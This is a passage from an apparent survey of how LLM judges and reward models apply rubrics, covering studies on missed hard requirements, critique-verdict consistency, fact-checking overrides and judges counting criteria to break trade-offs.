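The instructions to the models could also be read as allowing trade-offs, because they listed qualities to prioritize ("instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail, and harmlessness") without ranking them or specifying that an exact constraint was binding. As with the RubricBench prompt, a judge that detected a violation could reasonably weigh it against the level of detail. Land and Bikel released the models' written justifications, so other researchers could check how often this happened.

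Their audit also shows that a sensible verdict can easily be mistaken for a bias toward presentation. The benchmark RM-Bench tests whether judges prefer style to substance by pairing a concise correct answer with a detailed, well-formatted answer that contains an error. The method flagged 32 percent of the hardest chat pairs. Some of the concise answers were too short to be useful. When the user asked how to make escargot, for example, the "correct" answer summarized the recipe in one sentence, while the rejected answer gave ingredients, measurements and an oven temperature. A judge that prefers the detailed answer here isn't making an error, because the short one doesn't do what the user asked.

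### Claims with several conditions

Under the conjunction rule, a claim with several conditions is true only if all of them hold. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models apply this rule to claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. They wrote false claims in which the most prominent part was true and the error lay elsewhere. For example, one trial was open only to Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumor larger than 2 cm. The false claim gave the right disease and tumor size but said women of any ethnic background could enroll.

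All eight commercial models tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones. The drop ranged from 2.0 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on tables to 26.7 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, where its rejection rate fell from 87.3 to 60.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had smaller drops than Gemini, partly because it rejected so many claims overall. It accepted only 52.6 percent of the true claims about charts.

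Liu and colleagues believe that models check the most prominent condition and stop if the evidence supports it. They also had an LLM grade the models' reasoning on four aspects, and the lowest grade on one aspect is described as "Notes gaps but accepts". A model that fit this description would clearly have noticed a violation and overridden it. But Liu and colleagues report combined scores for all four aspects, so readers can't tell how often, if at all, models did this.

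Another of their experiments suggests that the models mostly failed to notice the violation. Giving them the relevant individual facts did not consistently help. When they also received the conclusions that follow from combining those facts, they rejected nearly all the false claims about trials and tables, though on charts they only returned to their original level. So on text and tables, the models usually enforced a condition once someone had spelled out the contradiction, but the judge in RubricBench's planet example had worked out the failure itself and still chose the failing answer.

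The models were probably misled by the most prominent part of the claim, which was true. Style doesn't seem to be the competing quality here either. When Liu and colleagues rewrote ordinary false claims in longer, more formal language, the models rejected them about as often as before.

### Professional compliance

In compliance work, a decision can be right for the wrong reasons. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers that correctly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline, although a valid waiver makes the deadline irrelevant. The other recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover it. Zhao and colleagues treat an answer as complete only if it states all the required grounds, supports them with the rules and evidence, and combines them correctly. On average, the six models they tested gave incomplete grounds for 40.2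 percent of their correct decisions.

They then tested whether eighteen judges and reward models could tell complete answers from incomplete ones when the decision was correct in both. The best evaluator rated a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one 57.26 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The LLM judges had a rubric that explicitly covered completeness, so vague instructions are not an obvious explanation for their low scores.

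This result is better evidence that judges miss omissions than that they trade requirements against explanation quality or structure. Both groups of answers had the correct decision, so the decision can't explain why a judge failed to separate them. Some of the omissions may also be harmless. If one failed condition is enough to reject an application, an answer can reach a sound decision without discussing the others, but Zhao and colleagues would still label it incomplete.

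Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, reports an apparent bias toward approval in a small test on health insurance appeals. The hard requirement was that a treatment meet the insurer's criteria. Two standard prompting methods got six and five of eleven cases right, and Seck found that they tended to overturn the insurer's refusal whether or not the criteria were met. Since the cases were balanced between outcomes, always overturning the refusal would score about as well.

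The systems in this test decided cases themselves rather than grading another model's answers. It is unclear whether they noticed the unmet criteria and, if they did, what outweighed them. The test covered only eleven cases and used Seck's own system as the competitor, so it justifies little more than a larger study. Sarkar's test of financial promotions was somewhat larger, but its judge misread the violations rather than overriding them.

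### When a judge follows the rubric too literally

A judge can also notice a failure and still pass the answer for reasons unrelated to soft qualities. Under one evaluation's guidelines, the judge had to look for false claims about a particular subject. A user asked about that subject, and the model discussed a different one. The judge wrote that the answer had failed to address the question, but passed it because it made no claims about the subject and so contained no false ones.

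The judge passed the answer on the only criterion it had, because an answer that makes no claims about a subject can't make false ones. A gate on that criterion would have passed the answer too. The judge's finding and verdict seem to conflict as they do in the soft-constraint fallacy, but here the judge didn't trade the failure against clarity or organization.

Whether the verdict was wrong depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the aim was to count false claims, a pass is defensible, although "not applicable" would be more informative. If a pass was meant to show that the answer was useful, the rubric also needed a criterion that the answer address the question. Adding one would fix this case, but rubric writers can't foresee every way an answer might fail. A judge that applies an incomplete rubric literally will therefore tend to report too few failures.

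This makes it harder to write instructions that prevent the soft-constraint fallacy. Instructing a judge to ignore everything outside the checklist, as in the RubricBench prompt, should stop it from rewarding an explanation that the rubric doesn't require, but it also gives the judge a reason to ignore a serious failure that the rubric omits.

The table compares the evidence from these tasks.

| Task | Hard requirement | Competing quality | Strength of evidence |
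|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | No fatal logical error | Partial progress, good presentation | One case of a noticed flaw that earned half credit; high rates of wrong passes, probably mostly missed flaws |
| Code patches | The patch passes the tests | Other rubric criteria met | Measured overlap in scores; defect missed in the Astropy case, and the formula allows trading |
| Exact constraints | The answer meets the stated constraint | Fluency | Pattern reported without a rate; recognition not shown |
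| Claims with several conditions | The evidence supports every condition | A prominent condition that is true | Measured drops of 2 to 27 points; violations probably missed |
| Rule-based decisions | The answer states all required grounds | None isolated | Measured detection close to guessing; recognition not shown |
| Insurance appeals | The treatment meets the criteria | Possible bias toward approval | Eleven cases; recognition not shown |
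| Search for false claims | The answer addresses the question (missing from the rubric) | Literal compliance with the rubric | One case; failure noticed, but no soft quality involved |

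## Why noticing a violation does not settle the verdict

An LLM judge writes its critique and its verdict in the same way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far, and the software picks one. Let x be the prompt, including the answers, c the critique and v the verdict. A judge that writes the critique first produces the pair with probability

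P(c, v | x) = P(c | x) × P(v | x, c)

The last term includes both c and x, so the critique can influence the verdict, but the verdict also depends directly on the answers, including any merits the critique left out. Training usually makes a verdict that contradicts the critique unlikely, but not impossible. A gate in code receives only the judge's findings, so its result can't depend directly on the answers.

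If the judge gives its verdict first, the probability becomes P(v | x) × P(c | x, v). The critique then comes too late to affect the verdict and can only justify it, but asking for a critique can still change the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation after the yes or no, and the third also asked for corrected code if the answer was no. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2 percent of correct programs with the first prompt, 58.5 percent with the second and 73.2 percent with the third.

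The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so GPT-4o's explanations can't have caused the increase. Asking for them must have made a rejection more likely. Other models reacted less, and these judges were too strict, whereas the soft-constraint fallacy makes a judge too lenient. But the result shows that a verdict can depend on parts of the prompt unrelated to the answer's quality.

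### Picking a side when the evidence conflicts

The most detailed evidence that a model can recognize something and leave it out of its verdict comes from fact-checking. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges a claim, some evidence and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence, or not enough evidence. A cherry-pick override occurs when the correct label is "conflicting" and the judge picks "supported" or "refuted". For example, the evidence refuted the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models chose "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

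Xu tested four newer models on 285 claims from the dataset AVeriTeC, 150 of them labeled as conflicting. The models received the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a failed search can't explain why they ignored one side. The prompt also favored the right label. It described four situations that count as conflicting, included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". The models still picked a side on 21.3 to 48.0 percent of the conflicting claims.

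To find out whether the judges had missed the conflict, Xu asked each one again in a new conversation that contained only the claim and the evidence. The judge had to say whether the evidence included both material support and material refutation, and quote a passage for each. Xu set several conditions for this test in advance, including that a judge recognize the conflict in at least 70 percent of the claims it had itself labeled as conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met the conditions. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, recognized only 56 and 54 percent of the conflicts they had reported earlier, so Xu draws no conclusion about those two judges.

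GPT-5.6 Terra detected the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly picked a side (66 percent), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62 percent). On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, the models falsely reported a conflict only 7.5 and 11.6 percent of the time, respectively.

So these two judges could see the conflict in most of the claims they got wrong. This doesn't prove they saw it when they gave their verdicts, because the second question drew their attention to it. In the remaining third of the claims, they may have misread the evidence.

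Another of Xu's experiments comes closer to the soft-constraint fallacy. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against a claim. In a new conversation, it then received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of these its own list contained evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of 33 such verdicts for Claude Sonnet 5, 27 of 58 for gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 37 for Mistral Small 4. However, a fact-checker can rightly list a weak objection and then reject it, and the counts don't show how strong the listed items were.

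The labels are another weakness. Two reviewers independently labeled 20 claims as a trial run for a larger review that Xu did not complete. One reviewer thought three claims should stay "conflicting" and the other thought two should, but they did not agree on any of the same claims. If people disagree this much about which claims are conflicting, some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings of the evidence. Xu therefore presents the rates as measured against the dataset's labels, without human confirmation.

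The judges also picked a side on 8.6 to 28.6 percent of the 35 claims that AVeriTeC labels as having too little evidence. On VitaminC-Mixed, a dataset in which Xu created conflicts by joining contradictory sources, three of the four models picked a side more often when evidence was missing than when it conflicted. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be a general tendency to give a definite answer.

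Cherry-pick override is therefore closely analogous to rubric trading, but not an instance of it. In both, a judge can identify a fact that should determine the verdict and then give a different verdict. But Xu's judges had no hard requirement to weigh against a clearer or better-organized answer. Xu also disabled or minimized the models' reasoning, the text that many current models write before their visible answer, so a judge that reasons at length might do better.

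### What changed the fact-checking verdicts

Xu's instructions made a large difference. A neutral prompt that only named and briefly defined the four labels raised the error rate to around 60 percent for every model. The table gives the percentage of conflicting claims on which each judge picked a side.

| Judge | Detailed prompt | Neutral prompt | Detailed prompt, evidence listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
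| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3 | 63.3 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0 | 64.4 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0 | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |

An intermediate prompt kept the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to reduce it to one side, but dropped the examples and the list of situations. GPT-5.6 Terra did as well with this prompt as with the detailed one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did nearly as well, but the other two models did much worse. For the two stronger models, then, most of the detailed prompt's benefit came from stating the rule plainly. Rubric prompts that never say which items are binding lack such a statement, as the neutral prompt does.

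The detailed prompt may also have made judges report conflicts that weren't there. Xu contradicts himself or herself on this point, stating in one place that such false reports fell under the neutral prompt and in another that the detailed prompt produced fewer of them. The first statement fits the way the results table defines its changes. It is also what we would expect, since the detailed prompt contains arguments for "conflicting" throughout. The difference was 2 to 15 false reports per 100 one-sided claims, depending on the model.

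Listing the evidence first helped three of the four models, though some of the gain came from a general shift toward "conflicting". GPT-5.6 Terra stopped picking a side on 24 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had originally done so and started on 7 others, a net drop of 17, but it also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. Mistral Small 4 corrected 14 of its errors on conflicting claims and made 19 new ones. Some of these changes are probably noise, since 22 percent of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts changed when Xu ran the same prompt through a second provider.

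Voting did not solve the problem either. The panel of three older models, each of which could use all four labels, picked a side on 18.7 percent of the conflicting claims. Xu had all three votes for 27 of these errors. The judges were unanimous in 14 of them, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had not picked a side. When any single vote for "conflicting" could block a one-sided verdict, the error rate fell to 10.0 percent, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78 to 67 percent.

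Confidence thresholds have a similar drawback. The panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly picked a side and 0.93 when it rightly did, so a threshold that removes many of the errors also removes many correct verdicts. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.90 lowered the error rate to 10.7 percent, but also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims to 65 percent. In a separate run, Xu had one of the panel's three models break each claim into parts and flag those with mixed evidence. Using these flags to block one-sided verdicts gave almost the same trade-off, with a 10.0 percent error rate and 65 percent accuracy.

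The probability of the verdict word reveals even less. Xu's judges wrote a short reasoning passage before their verdict. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, gave its chosen verdict word a probability of at least 0.99998 every time. In the 57 cases where it wrongly picked a side, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely tokens. Its answer was fixed by the end of the reasoning passage, if not before. For a rubric judge that writes out its reasons, the critique is therefore the place to look for a trade, particularly where it moves from the findings to a winner.

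### Do critiques and verdicts agree?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges' critiques support their own verdicts on answers to medical and scientific questions. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, assessed one rubric criterion at a time, and a larger model then decided whether each critique supported its verdict. There were eight settings, one for each combination of judge, subject area and the two models that wrote the answers.

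In seven of the eight, critique and verdict agreed more often when the judge gave the verdict first. A critique written after the verdict can be shaped to fit it, so we would expect high agreement even if the reasons in the critique played no part in the decision. The higher agreement is therefore not evidence that verdict-first judges reason better. Putting the verdict first also made the judges more likely to mark a criterion as met, including criteria that the answer had failed, which is the more dangerous error when the criterion is a hard requirement.

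In the critique-first format, the judge had only one criterion to assess and was told to return "false" if any part of it wasn't met. When it wrote that the answer failed but returned "true", it couldn't have been trading the failure against another rubric item, though it could have been crediting a merit from outside the rubric. Some of these contradictions therefore seem to be slips. Assessing all the criteria in a single call made the slips considerably more common for the 3-billion-parameter judge but had mixed effects on the larger one. Some apparent contradictions may also be mistakes by the auditing model.

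*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested more directly whether the stated reasons determine the verdict. Five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries. Each summary was labeled as coming from a language model or an older extraction method, though in most tests one model had written both as paraphrases of each other. When the true labels replaced false ones, the judges changed their verdicts 76 to 85 percent of the time, although the summaries stayed the same. An explanation that cited accuracy or completeness can't have given the real reason for those changes.

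The explanations also changed in cases where changing the labels left the verdict the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, distances that large would mean that the numerical representations of the two texts point in largely opposite directions. That is implausible for two explanations of the same comparison, so the size of this effect is doubtful.

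Telling the judges to consider four criteria before deciding barely helped, and they still changed 76 to 82 percent of their verdicts. A stricter procedure, Proof-Before-Preference, reduced this to between 5 and 22 percent. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations and no verdict. It then scores the summaries using only those notes and adds up the scores. However, judges using this procedure called 82 to 94 percent of the pairs a tie when they saw no labels. That was the right answer for paraphrases, but it left few preferences to reverse. The experiment doesn't show how well the procedure works when one answer breaks a rule, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

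Writing a critique before the verdict seems to help many judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) told judges to give verdicts without explanation, and most became less consistent. Weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, but on harder comparisons some of the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were at least as consistent as before. For those models, the decision may not depend much on the visible critique. These results measure only consistency, so they don't show whether the verdicts were correct.

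### Reading preferences from a judge's internal states

A critique is only part of what a judge computes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for better judgments in the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Without changing the judge, they trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict human preferences from these numbers.

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6 percent of the time, while the probe matched them 84.6 percent of the time. But always choosing the shorter answer would be right about 80 percent of the time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for a control with shuffled labels. This lower figure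 is more meaningful, and it shows that the activations contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that a probe can decode a preference from the judge's activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the decoded preference to reach its verdict. Their evidence supports the first two but not the third. The probe learns from human labels, so it may combine information that the judge never combined. A successful probe is therefore weaker evidence that the judge noticed a violation than a critique that names it.

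Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that they could change a verdict by editing activations a little over halfway through the network's layers, but could not read the verdict directly until about nine tenths of the way through. These layers all belong to the computation of a single token, so a verdict that forms in the middle layers can still depend on every word of a critique the judge has already written. The finding therefore does not prove that judges decide early and justify the decision afterwards.

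The probe also loses its advantage when judges score answers one at a time against a rubric, the format most relevant to rubrics. On two sets of answers scored this way, it did no better than the judges' own scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram expected this because, with only one answer, differences in length or position can't distort a comparison. Internal read-outs may therefore help most with holistic comparisons like those in RubricBench, though they have not yet shown that a judge registered a particular failed requirement.

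### Training the verdict without the critique

Developers often train judges by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A judge that compares two answers usually receives a reward of 1 if its choice matches the human preference and 0 otherwise. Its critique is not scored separately, so careful and careless critiques receive the same reward if they lead to the same choice.

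With only two options, a judge can easily pick the right one for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with those of human annotators. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. This mismatch was very rare in mathematics, because a correct answer is hard to guess from so many possibilities.

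*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example with a hard requirement. A user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100, which the human expert took to mean characters. Only one of the two answers met the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly chose that answer but never checked the length. It relied on a heading that described the answer as "Under 100 Characters", and it also praised the emoji. Relying on the heading would have led it to the wrong choice if the heading had been false.

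Training on verdicts alone can make critiques worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured what share of human experts' specific reasons a judge model reproduced. That share fell from 25.1 percent before training to 21.1 percent after training only on correct verdicts. The share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 percent. The model's verdicts improved over the same training, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

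Both groups propose to reward the critique as well. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two scores:

R = R(reasons) × R(verdict)

The first score is higher when the judge gives more of the human reasons and ranks them near the top of its list. The second is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge gets no credit for a correct verdict if none of its reasons match. Training this way raised the share of human reasons reproduced to 37.2 percent and nearly eliminated one-sided praise. Compared with training on verdicts alone, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 84.9 to 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and from 75.7 to 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, another test of judges. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, the share of reasons reproduced rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 percent.

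Wang, Wang and colleagues use a milder rule. A wrong verdict scores 0 and a correct one scores 1, plus a bonus if its critique resembles the human one. Most datasets have no human critiques, so they train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the bonus for those. They report that the critique bonus raised their 7-billion-parameter judge's average over seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 64.8 percent. But the seven scores they list for the improved judge average 63.4, so the gain appears to be about 2 points rather than 3. They also used the judge to train another model, and LLM judges preferred that model's answers in 52.3 percent of comparisons, against 39.4 percent for a model trained with the verdict-only judge.

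These rewards improve critiques, but they don't check that the verdict follows from the critique. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Rewarding both the reasons and the verdict makes good reasons and correct verdicts occur together more often, which should reduce such contradictions. However, neither group measures how often a judge still names a failed requirement and excuses it. The human preferences used for training also include no binding requirements. If annotators preferred a clear explanation to a complete answer, a judge trained on their choices and reasons would learn the same preference.

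### Three explanations and the tests that separate them

The soft-constraint fallacy could arise in at least three ways. The judge may pick a winner early and then write a critique that supports that choice. It may write a sound critique that has no effect on the verdict. Or it may let other merits outweigh the failed requirement, as an ordinary reviewer might.

The experiment by Tapwal and colleagues is the best evidence for early verdicts, but it used small models and pairs with no real difference in quality. Early verdicts also don't explain RubricBench's planet example well, because the judge recorded a failure by the answer it went on to choose. A critique written to justify that choice would probably have played down the failure or left it out.

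In ordinary comparisons, judges seldom seem to write a sound critique that has no effect on their verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Their measure may hide some exceptions, though, because it counts a critique as flawed if its main points aren't similar enough to the human ones. A critique that names the decisive failure but surrounds it with praise for the wrong answer could therefore be counted as flawed. Xu's experiment with evidence lists also suggests that what a judge writes has some effect, since three of the four models picked a side less often when shown their own lists.

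Deliberate weighing fits the planet example best, because the judge cited the better explanation as its reason for choosing the incomplete answer. It would also explain why stating the rule helped Xu's judges so much. But that result can't settle the question, because the judge reads the rule before it writes anything. The rule could just as easily change an early verdict, as the request for an explanation did in Jin and Chen's study.

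Three experiments on rubric judges would separate the explanations better. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | Early verdict, justified afterwards | Sound critique with no effect | Deliberate weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the written finding on the hard requirement, then let the judge continue | Verdict rarely changes | Verdict rarely changes | Verdict often changes |
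| Change an irrelevant label that is known to sway the verdict | Findings change along with the verdict | Findings stay the same | Findings stay the same, and the verdict changes only if the judge gives the label weight |
| Ask for a critique and verdict on the hard requirement alone | They agree | They sometimes contradict each other | They agree |

Which error occurs may differ between models, and a single judge could make all three. Each needs a different remedy. If the judge deliberately weighs a violation against other criteria, it may need only a clear statement that some criteria are binding. If the judge's critique is sound but has no effect on the verdict, code can compute the verdict from the findings. But if the judge adjusts its findings to fit an early verdict, code that relies on those findings will repeat the error.

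## How judges resolve conflicts that the rubric leaves open

Blaming a judge for trading away a hard requirement makes sense only if its instructions marked the requirement as hard. When a plain checklist leaves two criteria in conflict, the judge has to supply its own priority between them before it can name a winner. Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when the judge names a winner without stating that priority. The term describes the verdict, not the judge's internal process, so it applies whether the judge weighed the criteria carefully or guessed.

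### When a rubric supports a verdict

The test that Pan and colleagues propose starts from the weighted sum. Let xᵢ be 1 if only answer A meets criterion i, −1 if only answer B does, and 0 if the answers are equal on it. If the weights add up to 1, A's lead over B is

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

A rubric without fixed weights permits a whole set of weightings, W. Some of them may give A a large lead and others a small or negative one, so the lead has a range:

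[lowest lead over W, highest lead over W]

The rubric supports A if A's lowest lead over B is above zero, because A then wins under every permitted weighting. It supports B if A's highest lead is below zero. In all other cases the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks, "How can I get to campus?" Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and the table shows two of the weightings it permits.

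| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total for A | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total for B | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A leads by 0.40 under the first weighting and trails by 0.40 under the second, so the rubric supports neither answer. A judge might guess correctly that this user wants a quick recommendation, but it would be relying on its view of the user, not on the rubric.

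If a rubric implies only that every criterion counts for something, one answer beats another only if it does better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which economists call Pareto dominance. Such a rubric leaves every conflict between criteria open, even when one answer is better on nine criteria and worse on one.

Information about priorities shrinks W, the set of permitted weightings. It can settle an open conflict, but it can't reverse a verdict the rubric already supported. Marking a requirement as hard is one way to add such information. If the rubric gives a hard requirement more than half of the total weight, the only answer that meets it wins under every permitted weighting.

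One sentence in the rubric would therefore settle the choice between the two cake recipes, however many soft criteria the almond cake meets. If both recipes contain nuts, though, the nut criterion doesn't distinguish them, and any conflict among the soft criteria remains unresolved. Pan and colleagues note that a veto needs a separate rule.

### Judges that count criteria

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges withhold a verdict when they should. A program generates simple questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and a pair of answers to each. Each answer is judged on five yes/no criteria: whether it is correct, includes two supporting facts, follows a format, stays under a word limit and contains a required word. A second program checks every answer, so the correct results are known. In 2,566 of the 4,200 pairs, one answer meets every criterion the other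 meets and at least one more. In 289 pairs, the two answers have identical results. The other 1,345 are conflicts, in which each answer meets at least one criterion that the other fails.

A judge that reads the answers could misjudge a criterion, so the main test omits the answers. The judge sees only a list such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", without the names of the criteria. Under the prompt's rules, the judge must choose the dominant answer if there is one, report equality if all the results are the same, and return "underdetermined" if there is any conflict. It must not infer weights, priorities or a majority rule.

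Pan and colleagues ran this test on six open-weight models, with reasoning switched off where the model allowed it. All six were right on every pair that wasn't a conflict, so they could apply at least part of the rule. On the conflicts, the models named an unsupported winner in 9 to 81 percent of cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels A and B and ran every pair again. The table shows how many of the 1,345 conflicts each judge handled in each way.

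| Judge | Named a winner (original labels) | Chose the same answer both times | Chose the answer labeled A both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 | 766 |

The third column adds up to 577 choices that stayed the same after the swap. All of them went to the answer that led on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned this majority rule. The judges never made a stable choice on the 518 conflicts in which the answers led on equal numbers of criteria. A preference for the criterion at one position in the list doesn't explain the pattern, since the best-fitting position, the fifth, matches only 441 of the 577 choices.

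But the stable choices make up only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported verdicts in the first run. GLM-4-9B's very high rate comes mostly from choosing whichever answer was labeled A. Mistral-Small-24B combined the two tendencies, naming a winner only when the answer with more criteria was also labeled A. The result is good evidence that these judges count criteria, but counting doesn't explain all of their mistakes.

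Pan and colleagues gave the same six models an ordinary prompt that showed the full answers and the named criteria and asked which answer was better overall. The models could declare a tie, but they named a winner on 97 to 100 percent of a subset of 849 conflicts. The prompt didn't tell them to withhold a verdict, so they violated no instruction, but something other than the rubric was deciding these verdicts. In a companion set, swapping the order of the answers changed between 22 and 65 percent of the verdicts on such pairs, beyond the changes that occurred when the models repeated the task.

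Counting is particularly bad for hard requirements because it gives them the same weight as every other item. On a five-item rubric, that weight is 0.2, but a hard requirement needs more than 0.5 so that the other items together can't outweigh it. With equal weights, one soft merit can offset the requirement, and two can outweigh it. The nut-free recipe loses to the almond cake this way, by two items to one, and RubricBench's judge counted the same way in the quarterback case.

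The number of votes also depends on how the author divides the rubric. "Contains no nuts" is hard to split, but "Explains the method well" easily becomes separate items for giving a reason for each step, defining the terms and including an example. Each new item adds a vote, so authors who follow the usual advice to test one thing per item can give explanation and structure more influence without intending to.

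### What reasoning changes

On anonymous lists, letting the judge reason before it answers almost eliminates the problem. Pan and colleagues tested three models on all 243 combinations of five results, 180 of which are conflicts. They presented each one in both label orders and three formats, with three random seeds. With reasoning off, the models named an unsupported winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts, or about 21 percent. With reasoning on, they did so twice and answered every case of dominance and equality correctly, so they weren't just declining to choose.

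In one of the two remaining errors, Qwen3-8B overlooked an entry that favored B. In the other, EXAONE-4.0-32B acknowledged that four criteria conflicted with one, but still chose the answer that the four favored, which was a forbidden trade. This happened only once in nearly ten thousand judgments.

With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on 79 percent of conflicts when the results came as a list of words, and on 8 percent when they came as a table with one row per criterion. The rule and the facts were the same in both formats, so the high rate can't reflect a consistent tendency to side with the majority.

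Judges usually have to read the answers themselves, so they can again misjudge a criterion. On 200 TradeoffBench conflicts with the full text, each shown in both orders, Qwen3-8B named a winner 84 times out of 400 despite the explicit rule, and Qwen3.8-27B did so 31 times. GPT-6.1-sol, the one frontier model in the study, never did. Because the judges returned only a verdict, the two Qwen models' errors could come from misreading the answers or from breaking the rule.

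Pan and colleagues then removed the rule and asked GPT-6.1-sol for its findings on each criterion and an overall assessment. The model could still answer "underdetermined" and did so 220 times. It named a winner 176 times (44 percent), even though its own findings showed a conflict in every case. In 119 of those verdicts it gave no premise that would justify the choice, and 52 of the 119 contained no explanation at all. When it did state a premise, the most common one was that one answer met more criteria.

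The size of the majority had a strong effect on whether it chose:

| Criteria won by each answer | Cases | Named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5.4% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8.3% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66.0% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83.3% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83.3% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 95.8% |

When one answer did better on more criteria, GPT-6.1-sol always chose that answer if it named a winner. So even a strong reasoning model tends to count criteria when it has no rule for resolving conflicts. However, the tasks are artificial, and some criteria are trivial, such as including a required word. The table also doesn't separate conflicts over correctness from conflicts over length, and counting does little harm when only format and brevity are in dispute.

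Pan and colleagues also tested the judges on real answers from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They used the 23 pairs on which all four raters saw the same conflict, such as one answer being more helpful and the other more truthful. With the explicit rule in the prompt, the correct response was always to withhold a verdict, so every named winner was an error. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable outputs, Qwen3-8B in 25 of 46, Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46 and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29.

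None of these verdicts broke the rule as the judge had applied it. In every case, one answer dominated the other in the judge's own findings, so the judge had missed the conflict that the four people saw.

### Is the rubric or the judge at fault?

In one part of the MultiPref study, Pan and colleagues gave the judges the human findings on each criterion and changed only the instructions about trade-offs. Without a rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 36 of 45 conflicts, and each time it stated the priority it had used. With the rule, it named none in 46. Qwen3.5-9B went from naming a winner in all 44 conflicts to naming none. This suggests that these two reasoning judges traded one criterion against another because the instructions didn't say how to handle trade-offs.

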